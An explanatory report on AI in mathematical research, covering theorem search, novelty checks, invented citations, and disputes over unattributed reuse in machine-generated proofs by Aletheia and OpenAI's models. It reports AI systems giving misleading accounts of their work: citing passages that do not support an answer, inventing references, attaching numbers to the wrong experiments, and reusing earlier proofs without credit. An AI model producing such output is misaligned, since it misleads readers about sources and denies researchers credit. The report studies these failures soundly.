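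How often a model answers from memory depends on how implausible the false value is. One model did so 4.6 percent of the time when the date was changed by two to five years and 16.3 percent when it was changed by more than a century. The result for automatic checking is more robust. Programs that test whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling which answers came from memory and which came from the passages. In one model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the value given, yet the checker gave these answers a higher average support score than the others.

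A mathematical version of this test would be harder to interpret. Researchers could change a constant in a retrieved lemma and see which constant appears in the proof. If the original constant appeared, the model might have reproduced it from memory, or it might have detected the error and worked out the right value, which it could not do for a date in an encyclopedia.

Even a model with access to the right source may not read it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used its normal web search, it answered from the short previews in the results, without opening a page, 53.6 percent of the time. In a controlled version with seven model set-ups, 6.4 percent of answers based only on previews cited a page that contradicted them, compared with 2.3 percent when the model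 had opened the page it cited. A preview of a mathematics paper is likely to contain the title and part of the abstract, but a lemma's assumptions are usually deep inside the paper.

### Why mathematical sources are hard to find

A search engine has to match different versions of the same idea, such as the two forms of the handshake argument, across millions of papers. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoremSearch, which uses a language model to write a short description of each theorem in plain English and compares queries with these descriptions. In a test with a small text-comparison model, searching the descriptions put the right theorem among the first 20 results for 25.2 percent of queries, compared with 9.0 percent for searching the original LaTeX typesetting code.

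Many statements also make little sense alone. "Let G be as above. Then f is injective" could come from thousands of papers. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier definitions and results each statement depends on, and rewrites the statements in order so that each one includes what it needs from those before it.

A lemma may also be in a paper about something else. Google and chatbots rely heavily on titles and abstracts, which seldom mention minor lemmas. TheoremSearch gives every lemma its own entry, and lemmas are the largest group in its collection, at about 3.3 million of 9.2 million statements. But an index of labelled statements can miss a result that the author mentioned only in passing, such as the 1981 remark that answered one of the Erdős problems in the Gemini study.

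Methods are even harder to trace. The instructions for writing TheoremSearch's descriptions exclude details of proofs, and Matlas also indexes statements. If a model takes a counting argument from a paper on networks and uses it to prove something about prime numbers, the two theorems may have nothing in common. A search for the new theorem would then miss the old paper, even if the paper is in the collection.

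### How well theorem search works

To test TheoremSearch, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they remembered, without looking at the collection. The table shows how often each tool had the right result among its first 20:

| Tool | Right theorem | Right paper |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | not reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | not reported |
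| Google, preprints only | not possible | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | not possible | 2.7% |

Re-sorting the results with a second model raised TheoremSearch's figure for papers to 63.1 percent but left the figure for theorems unchanged. Newer versions of both chatbots have since come out and may do better. However, every theorem in the test was in the collection, and the people searching already knew what it said. Someone checking a machine-generated lemma does not know whether an earlier version exists or how its author would have phrased it.

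Coverage is a separate limitation. TheoremSearch takes 99.5 percent of its statements from the preprint server arXiv, which started in 1991. It could find the lemma from the invented 1968 paper only if a later text in the collection repeated it. Matlas has 8.07 million statements from 1826 to 2025, taken from journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. It could include the 1968 paper only if it appeared in one of 180 journals. Ju and colleagues chose these journals by how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite them. Ju and colleagues do not report how often Matlas finds the right result.

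After finding a paper, a model must still find the right theorem in it and check that the theorem's assumptions fit the proof. *Re²Math* (2026) tests whether models can find a theorem that fills a particular gap in a research proof. Even when the models were given the source that the proof's author had used, the best one succeeded in only 12.7 percent of cases, and several were below 3 percent. The models also tended to write search queries that were too general. In one case, a model correctly identified the kind of result it needed but searched only for the name of a standard theorem.

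Mathematicians who use these tools can be more enthusiastic. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 report commissioned by Grok's developer xAI, two mathematicians praised the model's literature search. One said it sometimes found obscure but correct references. Such reports show that a model can find sources experts would miss, but not how often it fails.

### When a search finds nothing

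A failed search is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. Suppose that 30 percent of the lemmas in a collection of machine proofs are already in the literature, and that a search finds a known lemma 45 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the lemma is known anyway is

```
0.30 × 0.55 / (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70) ≈ 0.19
```

The unsuccessful search has lowered the probability from 30 to 19 percent. The starting figure is invented, but the calculation shows why one such search is only weak evidence. Repeating the search with other tools helps less than it would if the tools failed independently, because the same unusual notation may cause all of them to miss a source.

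Mossel describes how such a failure can become a claim of discovery. Models usually avoid calling a result new. When a user asks whether a result is new, the model reports that it could not find it by searching, and the user then declares it new.

People make this mistake without AI too. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5 percent of which were withdrawn because their results were already in the literature.

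In a widely reported case in October 2025, the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used thousands of GPT-5 queries to look for existing work on Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom lists a problem as open if he does not know of a solution. Sellke and Sawhney found published solutions to ten problems and partial results on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he was unaware of. Weil deleted the post.

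In this case the model's search had found papers that the database lacked. The mistake was to treat "open" on the website as proof that nobody had solved the problem. It came to light quickly because the search had produced the references. If GPT-5 had written out the same solutions from memory, someone would have had to find the papers separately. Alexander and colleagues mention later cases in which AI tools "solved" Erdős problems that had been settled decades before. Erdős himself was an author of one of the earlier papers they cite, from 1977.

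Some researchers are trying to automate the check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a program that translates a statement into formal language, compares it with several reference collections, and assesses its novelty separately from its correctness. The program can wrongly label a statement as new if the earlier result is missing from those collections, so its verdict is most useful with a list of what it searched.

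### Invented references and misattributed numbers

A model that writes references without looking them up can invent them. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers and checked all 636 references. The cited work did not exist for 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's.

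Those models are now old, and searching makes invented citations easier to avoid, but models still produce them. In Saxena and colleagues' comparison, raters flagged hallucinated citations in 41 percent of responses that cited while writing and 37 percent of those that added citations afterward. These figures overstate how often the model invented sources, because the raters also counted real sources that were not in the reference collection. The model was also small by current standards.

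A real source attached to the wrong claim is harder to notice than an invented reference, which is fairly easy to expose because a reader can look for the work and fail to find it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied the corresponding problem with numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. They checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run.

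A simple check that looks for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of the result in the files. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

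The stricter checker left most claims uncertified, but annotators could also trace more than half of those (57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in the other). Treating every unverified number as false would have rejected more sound claims than bad ones.

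## Machine proofs that reused published work without credit

In the Aletheia study of 700 Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether each correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had in mind. Checking the proofs was easier. Later in 2026, mathematicians complained about missing credit in several of OpenAI's releases. Some of the proofs in question clearly rely on earlier work, while others only resemble a paper that they do not cite.

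### From 700 open problems to 13 answers

The team ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all the problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier marked 212 of them as correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then quickly removed wrong answers, leaving 27 candidates. Specialists examined these and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

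```
700   problems listed as open
212   answers that passed Aletheia's own check
       12   too ambiguous to grade
      200   clearly right or wrong
            137   fundamentally flawed
             63   technically correct
                   50   answer a question Erdős did not intend
                   13   answer the intended question
                          5   point to a published solution
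                          4   match a solution the team found later
                          4   apparently new
```

The 50 unintended answers rest on readings that often made the problems trivial. Many technical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition.

The four apparently new solutions are modest. Problems 654 and 1040 have several parts, and Aletheia solved one part of each. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team considers only problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, to be of somewhat wider interest. Its solution does not seem to come directly from any earlier argument.

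At one stage, Feng and colleagues had counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Every reduction came from questions about the literature, and none from an error in a proof. The team therefore calls its classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

Aletheia worked out eight solutions itself, not counting the five answers that pointed to a published solution, and half of the eight already existed in some form. Eight is a small number, and these problems are unusual. Feng and colleagues write that human results are very seldom redundant in this way, and they suggest an innocent reason for the difference: many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people also found the remaining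 solutions years ago and never considered them worth publishing.

They also name a less innocent possibility, "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attributing it. Neither a run's logs nor formal verification can rule this out.

### Problem 1089, step by step

The team's strongest suspicion concerns a problem about distances between points. Let g_d(n) be the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that always produces at least n different distances. Erdős asked for an estimate of g_d(n), and in particular whether g_d(n)/d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows.

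The case n = 3 shows how the solution works. The number g_d(3) is one more than the size of the largest set of points with at most two different distances between them.

One large set of points with only two distances between them consists of all strings of d + 1 digits with two ones and the rest zeros, where each string is treated as a point. Two strings that share a one differ in two places, so they are √2 apart. Two strings with no one in common differ in four places, so they are 2 apart. There are d(d + 1)/2 such strings. Their digits always add up to 2, so the points lie in a flat d-dimensional slice of the larger space. In three dimensions they are the six corners of an octahedron.

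For the upper limit, Aletheia cited a 1983 theorem by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, which allows at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. Together the two steps give

```
d(d + 1)/2 + 1  ≤  g_d(3)  ≤  (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 + 1
```

When divided by d², both ends approach 1/2 as d grows, so the limit exists and equals 1/2. For larger n, the same argument uses strings with n − 1 ones, and the limit is 1/(n − 1)!.

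The same Bannai and Bannai wrote the 1981 remark that had already answered the question. In its log, Aletheia never opens the 1981 paper but mentions the 1983 sequel many times, and the two papers have almost the same bibliographic details. Feng and colleagues call this "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

The log is good evidence that Aletheia used the 1983 paper, which its solution credits. The only established fact about the 1981 remark is that the solution does not cite it. A model trained on both papers could have learned the remark from one and associated it with the other. But anyone who knows the 1983 theorem needs only one more thing, a large set of points with few distances, and strings of zeros and ones are a natural place to look. "Very likely" may therefore be too strong.

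### The other rediscoveries

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and a co-author had asked whether only finitely many products of different coefficients of this kind are equal. Aletheia found a formula that gives one equal pair for every whole number from 3 upwards. Writing C(2m, m) for the coefficient, the first is

```
C(6,3) · C(8,4) · C(100,50)  =  C(4,2) · C(12,6) · C(98,49)
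```

The model GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later produced the same formula. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to be Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was on an internet forum, where one commenter had called it "too easy". No one has established more than the similarity. Both systems may have learned the formula from that forum or a similar page, but there may also be few simple formulas to find, in which case two capable solvers would naturally agree.

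For problem 659, the earlier source is a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which describes an argument by him and Ben Lund. The problem asks for a set of points with few different distances overall, in which any four points have at least three different distances between them. Aletheia's solution is essentially the same as theirs but also rules out one arrangement of four points that the post does not discuss. The team confirmed from the logs that Aletheia had not opened the post while working, but the post is old enough to have been in the training data, so it could still have been the source.

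Problem 935 offers better evidence of independence. After the study appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction was the same as one he had posted on 20 November 2025 under a closely related problem. Aletheia did not get it from him, because he posted it after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff and the logs showed no visit to the page. Both could still have drawn on older work, since the argument uses a standard equation and Feng and colleagues describe it as well known to experts. They moved the problem from the new solutions to the rediscoveries.

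It can be hard to tell whether a model found an argument in a source or rediscovered it. For problem 333, Aletheia retold an argument from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman and named the paper only in the last line. Without that line, the argument would have looked like Aletheia's own. For problem 652, it credited a theorem to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the team could find no such theorem. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians has a similar one with different exponents. Aletheia evidently relied on published work and tried to credit it, but got both the reference and the formula wrong.

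A new solution can also reuse an old method. Kevin Barreto, one of the study's authors, was partly responsible for GPT-5.2 Pro's earlier solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, and he stresses that they closely follow human arguments. The solution to problem 205 resembles an informal argument that van Doorn had posted on the website, and the other three appear to be inspired by work by Carl Pomerance. Barreto knows the arguments well, but his judgment rests on resemblance, since nobody traced how the model reached its solutions.

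### The Mellin transform in sphere packing

The first complaint about OpenAI's August release concerned its most celebrated result, which was on sphere packing, the problem of how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method that turns this problem into a search for a suitable function. The function and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a combination of waves, must both satisfy certain sign conditions. Every suitable function gives an upper limit on the density of packings.

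Nobody knew how fast the best such limit declines in high dimensions until OpenAI's manuscript determined the exact rate. In d dimensions, the density is at most about 2^(−0.6044d), compared with 2^(−0.5991d) in a bound from 1978, and no choice of function can improve the new rate. A Lean certificate confirms the proof.

The disputed step uses the Mellin transform. For a function g that depends only on the distance r from the origin, it is

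```
M_g(z) = ∫ g(r) · r^(z−1) dr        (r from 0 to infinity)
```

Its advantage is a simple relation between g and its Fourier transform ĝ:

```
M_ĝ(z) = π^(d/2 − z) · Γ(z/2) / Γ((d − z)/2) · M_g(d − z)
```

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. The Fourier transform of g is normally a complicated integral, but after the Mellin transform it amounts to replacing z with d − z and multiplying by a known factor. The bell curve e^(−πr²) is its own Fourier transform, so we can use it as a quick check. Its Mellin transform is ½ π^(−z/2) Γ(z/2), and substituting this into the right-hand side gives the same expression.

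The proof then builds a function g from any function that the Cohn–Elkies method allows. The Fourier transform of g is −g, and g is zero at the origin and never negative beyond some radius R. The integral of g is zero, so exactly half of the integral of |g| comes from points where g is negative, all of which lie within R of the origin. The Mellin relation limits how much of that integral can come from near the origin. In a high dimension d, almost none of it comes from within a distance of c√d if c is less than 1/π. R must therefore be at least about √d/π, which limits what the method can achieve. The proof shows that the method reaches this limit by modifying the Mellin transform of the bell curve to construct functions that come as close to the limit as desired.

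Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the tool. Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, had studied the best possible Cohn–Elkies functions in dimensions 8 and 24, and Section 5 of their paper looks at the Mellin transforms of these functions. The two works use the transform for different purposes:

| | Cohn and Miller, Section 5 | OpenAI's proof |
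|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 8 and 24 | Every dimension, as the number grows |
| Functions | The optimal ones | All the ones the method allows, and new ones built from the bell curve |
| Role of the Mellin transform | Its values show unexplained patterns of rational numbers | It turns the Fourier transform into a reflection, which the proof uses to bound the functions |

### Miller's complaint

Miller (2026) published *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* on 3 August, two days after the release. He was deeply impressed by the result but objects mainly to OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, the model-written account of the reasoning. In his view, it presents the use of the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as the work's first new idea, although he and Cohn had used it a decade earlier. He is sure their paper was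 in the training data and asks what else could explain the similarity. He also thinks the account should have made clear much sooner which ideas came from Cohn and his collaborators.

Miller adds that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as the first result. An hour later, the first result was OpenAI's posting.

He considers two explanations. OpenAI may have been careless about citations, or its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can no longer find the right source. He would like to believe the second. He is harsher in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, where he says that OpenAI is disregarding earlier researchers' work "in a deliberate way" and that this points to research misconduct. On 16 August he reported that the company had still not answered him.

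In the manuscript OpenAI released, the references for the sphere-packing chapter include two other papers that Miller co-authored but not the one from 2016. That paper would have been easy to find, because anyone checking whether this step was new would naturally search for the terms Miller used. The omission supports his charge of carelessness, whether the search was left to the model or to the people who prepared the manuscript.

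There is much less evidence that the model took the idea from the 2016 paper. The Mellin relation is textbook material. OpenAI's manuscript puts it in a section of preliminaries, describes part of the derivation as standard, and cites reference works for it. The model-written account also cites references there. Neither document explicitly claims the step is new, although a reader could easily get that impression from an account of how the ideas came together.

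A solver could also have arrived at the transform without the 2016 paper. The formula for the Fourier transform of such a function depends on the product of two distances, and the Mellin transform is a standard way to simplify formulas of that kind. OpenAI's account gives this as the reason for the step, but the model wrote the account afterwards, so it may not be the actual reason. The model may still have got the idea of trying the transform on these particular functions from the paper, and no public evidence rules that out.

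Scientific American writes that the proof hinges on an argument that first appeared in the 2016 paper. This claim goes beyond the documented overlap. Both the proof and the paper use the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions, but the proof also bounds functions in high dimensions, and nothing in Cohn and Miller's description of their Section 5 corresponds to that. Miller's own complaint is narrower. He compares OpenAI to an academic who announces a stunning result but plagiarises "less-critical details".

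### Two theorems behind the first non-sofic group

The complaint about the group theory proof was different, because that proof openly depends on the earlier work. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic example.

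Astra's proof that such a group exists builds on a 2016 theorem by Gábor Kun and a 2019 theorem by Kun and Andreas Thom. Scientific American at first described Thom's role incorrectly and published a correction. Rényi Institute (2026), the Budapest mathematics institute where Kun works, explains what each theorem contributes:

1. Kun's theorem is about groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. If finite graphs approximate such a group, a negligible change splits them into expanders, which are graphs so well connected that no large part is nearly cut off from the rest.
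2. Kun and Thom's theorem is about a second group whose operations commute with those of the first, so that their order makes no difference. If a good approximation sits on a single expander, every finite part of the second group's multiplication table must also occur in some finite group.

To use these theorems, Astra constructed a large group containing two subgroups that commute with each other, one with property (T) and the other a copy of Thompson's group V, which is infinite. Some finite part of V's multiplication table occurs in no finite group. If the large group were sofic and its approximation sat on a single expander, the second theorem would give a contradiction.

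But the second theorem requires a single expander, and the first supplies many. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with two identical expanders side by side. A permutation that swaps them commutes with the first group's action but keeps neither expander in place, so the second theorem can't be applied to one of them alone. Astra's main addition to this part of the proof was a way to match the expanders with one another and extract a single one on which V also acts, from which the contradiction follows.

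Thom discussed the proof on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Scientific American quotes him describing it as "creative and at the same time elementary". His view is useful evidence of how much Astra added, because he had helped to prove one of the theorems Astra used and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its contribution.

Kun and Thom have since strengthened the part of the argument about commuting groups, according to MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture*. The Cambridge mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio has constructed another non-sofic group, with further special properties.

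### A cited source and a misleading announcement

The manuscript credits the two theorems and, according to the Rényi Institute, explicitly names them as the two principal inputs to this part of the proof. The institute has an interest in drawing attention to Kun's work, so it would have had good reason to point out a missing citation. OpenAI's account of the reasoning also names Kun and Thom. Scientific American's general statement that the two results draw on recent ideas "without properly citing them" therefore does not fit this manuscript.

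The problem was in OpenAI's announcement, which first described all ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Its short description of the non-sofic result did not mention Kun or Thom. Fournier-Facio argues that their papers show the opposite of a stalemate. He believes OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas, and blames a "big PR machine" aimed at sounding as impressive as possible.

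The original wording is defensible for this problem if taken literally, because the main result was the existence of a non-sofic group, and nobody had found one before. But the wording also suggests that the field was at a standstill, which is hard to reconcile with the proof's reliance on a theorem from 2019. OpenAI later changed the wording, and Scientific American describes the new version as more accurate.

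An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The spokesperson also said that the company planned small updates to the paper that week, as is usual in academic publishing. This plan is reasonable, since authors often add missing references after posting a preprint. The spokesperson did not explain how the model had got the ideas.

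### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but criticised its treatment of earlier research. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI did not properly credit the human work the proof relies on.

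This criticism is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than Miller's because it concerns work that the proof builds on, not just a shared tool. It also comes from people who accepted the result. It is still a finding about credit, and poor attribution can result from haste or an inadequate literature search as well as from an intention to hide the use of earlier work.

### A measured rate in machine-written research

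It is hard to tell from individual complaints how common such reuse is, because they depend on someone who knows the earlier work happening to read the text that reuses it. To look for reuse systematically, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to search for existing work that resembled each one. In ordinary peer review, by contrast, a referee may judge an idea original simply because it is unfamiliar.

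The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 machine-written documents (24 percent) either paraphrased an existing work's method step by step or borrowed significantly from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents did not acknowledge their sources.

Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi tested them in controlled experiments and found them inadequate for catching reused ideas.

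A step-by-step match between two methods is stronger evidence of reuse than a single shared technique, because several independent choices would have to match by chance. But it does not show that the model learned from that particular paper, since later work may have repeated the method. The documents were also research proposals about language models, not proofs. The rate could be higher in mathematics, because short problems often have only one natural solution, or lower, because a proof of a truly open problem must contain at least one previously unpublished step.

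## Disputes over unpublished work entered into chatbots

Anyone who suspects that a machine's proof reuses a published paper can compare the two texts. This is much harder when the earlier work is a draft that a mathematician typed into a chatbot, because often only the mathematician and the company running the chatbot have copies. Two such disputes became public in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had put drafts about fluid equations into OpenAI's coding tool Codex before OpenAI solved a closely related problem. Andreas Thom had discussed extensions of his work with Gábor Kun in ChatGPT before OpenAI's model Astra used that work to construct a non-sofic group.

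### What each side proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes. For a fluid of constant density they are

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f        ∇·u = 0
```

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the moving fluid. On the right, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and f is an external force such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to 0 gives the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity. A solution "blows up" if the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

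One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether this can happen to a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. The official statement has four versions, and proving any one settles the problem. In versions A and B, the motion stays smooth forever without an external force, while in C and D it can break down under a smooth force.

With a force allowed, a mathematician can work backwards, by choosing a flow that blows up and letting the equation determine the force it needs:

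```
f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu
```

For most such flows, f becomes infinite too, which proves nothing. The terms on the right must grow without bound and still cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing forced blowups for simpler equations, but with rough forces. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea of his programme with Alpöge, and says that he and Alpöge contributed the extension to smooth forces, with a great deal of help from language models.

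| | No external force | Smooth external force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes equations | neither | OpenAI |

The entry at the bottom right settles the Millennium problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge also proved blowup for the Boussinesq equations, which include buoyancy, and for flow through porous material.

### The dates

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and the statement Buckmaster released alongside the results. The last entry comes from Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

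| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler and Boussinesq results | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
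| 5 September | | The Navier–Stokes proof is complete, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI staff twice | Finishes the Lean verification and proposes a coordinated release |
| 7 September | Publish three results with Lean proofs | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof with a Lean version |
| 9 September | | Denies that Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts had any influence |

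Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which they ran mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They used Astra only to write up and audit their arguments. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project, which had lasted about a year. According to the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, the pair also acknowledged using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof.

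The two sides published very different documents. According to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), OpenAI's proof is 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of Lean. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of his and Alpöge's papers and called the Euler write-up "AI slop". He had wanted several more weeks to make the proofs readable but says outside pressure forced the pair to publish.

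### Where the accounts conflict

Both sides agree that OpenAI started work after hearing something about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but their accounts of what it heard differ. OpenAI refers to rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and says it realised only later that these concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Neither account establishes whether what OpenAI heard included their method.

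Buckmaster's email of 3 September cannot have prompted the run, because counting back 88 hours from any time on 5 September gives a start on 1 or 2 September. But it may have arrived before OpenAI moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes. The company did this only after its agents had solved the Euler problem without an external force, which took about 50 hours. If the Euler work began with the rest of the run, the move came on 3 or 4 September. OpenAI attributes it to the Euler success. The email confirmed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a result but mentioned neither the equations nor a method, so it contained little mathematics to borrow. The reply asked for details in order "to avoid competing here", which suggests that at least one person at OpenAI saw a possible overlap while the agents were still running.

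The accounts also differ on how much people guided the search. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem and had tried easier ones first. OpenAI's announcement is closer to Buckmaster's version. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, added the Euler solution to the prompts, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. Bubeck says in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both descriptions could be accurate if people organised the search but contributed little mathematics.

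OpenAI's announcement describes the two sides' proofs as significantly different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Euler proofs do differ significantly, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the forcing approach, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. A step shared by the two proofs but absent from the earlier published work would be stronger evidence.

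Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own papers, and he apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company also offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster declined the offers made to him.

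Buckmaster's statement is more cautious than some reports of it. He regarded OpenAI's use of a forced blowup as a warning sign because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. But he had not seen the proof, and he wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

### Thom's question about his ChatGPT conversations

Thom's question concerns a step that goes beyond his published work. Astra's manuscript cites theorems by Kun and by Kun and Thom, and adds a method for matching expanders with one another. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes an email in which Thom says he and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing "the expander matching problem" with ChatGPT for months.

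He sent the email to Bubeck and his OpenAI colleague Mark Sellke shortly after the August release. He asked whether the conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. By Thom's account, Sellke answered in a single sentence: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

In September, Thom read OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes, which distinguishes between looking up a user's data and training on data derived from it. He objected that Sellke's answer had failed to preserve this distinction, although Thom's question had made it explicitly. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom now considers the answer misleading because he thinks it addressed only direct access. Sellke's sentence can also be read as denying both direct access and training. In that case, it was a stronger assurance than OpenAI at first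 gave about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and Thom wants to know what it was based on. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September.

Thom is also suspicious because Astra took the route he and Kun had developed, which surprised him since most researchers looking for a non-sofic group preferred methods based on quantum games. This is fairly weak evidence. Their theorems were public, and anyone who combined them would run into the problem of having several expanders instead of one. Machines are also less likely than people to avoid an unpopular route. Gamburd quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's assessment that language models succeed partly because they explore many paths that people would consider unpromising. Thom can compare his chats with OpenAI's manuscript, and an unusual construction in both would be much better evidence than the shared topic. He has not claimed to have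 proof.

On 29 June, about a month before the release, Thom switched off the ChatGPT setting that allows OpenAI to train on his conversations. He points out that the change does not apply to earlier chats and that users cannot check whether OpenAI follows the setting.

He also argues that removing names and other identifying details from data (de-identification) does not solve the problem, because "it does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea." The copied lemma `aux_17`, for example, kept Rivera's argument without Rivera's name. De-identification protects a user's privacy, but it can make unattributed reuse harder to detect because the data no longer shows whose idea it was.

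### Four routes from private work to a proof

Private work can influence a machine's proof in at least four ways, and each would leave different records:

| Route | What reaches the proof | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up chats | The text of a draft | Logs of access to user data, and the agents' full logs |
| Training on chats | Changes in the model's weights | Account settings, and lists of the data in each training run |
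| A hint from a person | A method, or a choice of which version to try | Dated prompts and staff messages |
| Knowing that a problem has been solved | A reason to spend more effort on it | Dated decisions about which problems to run |

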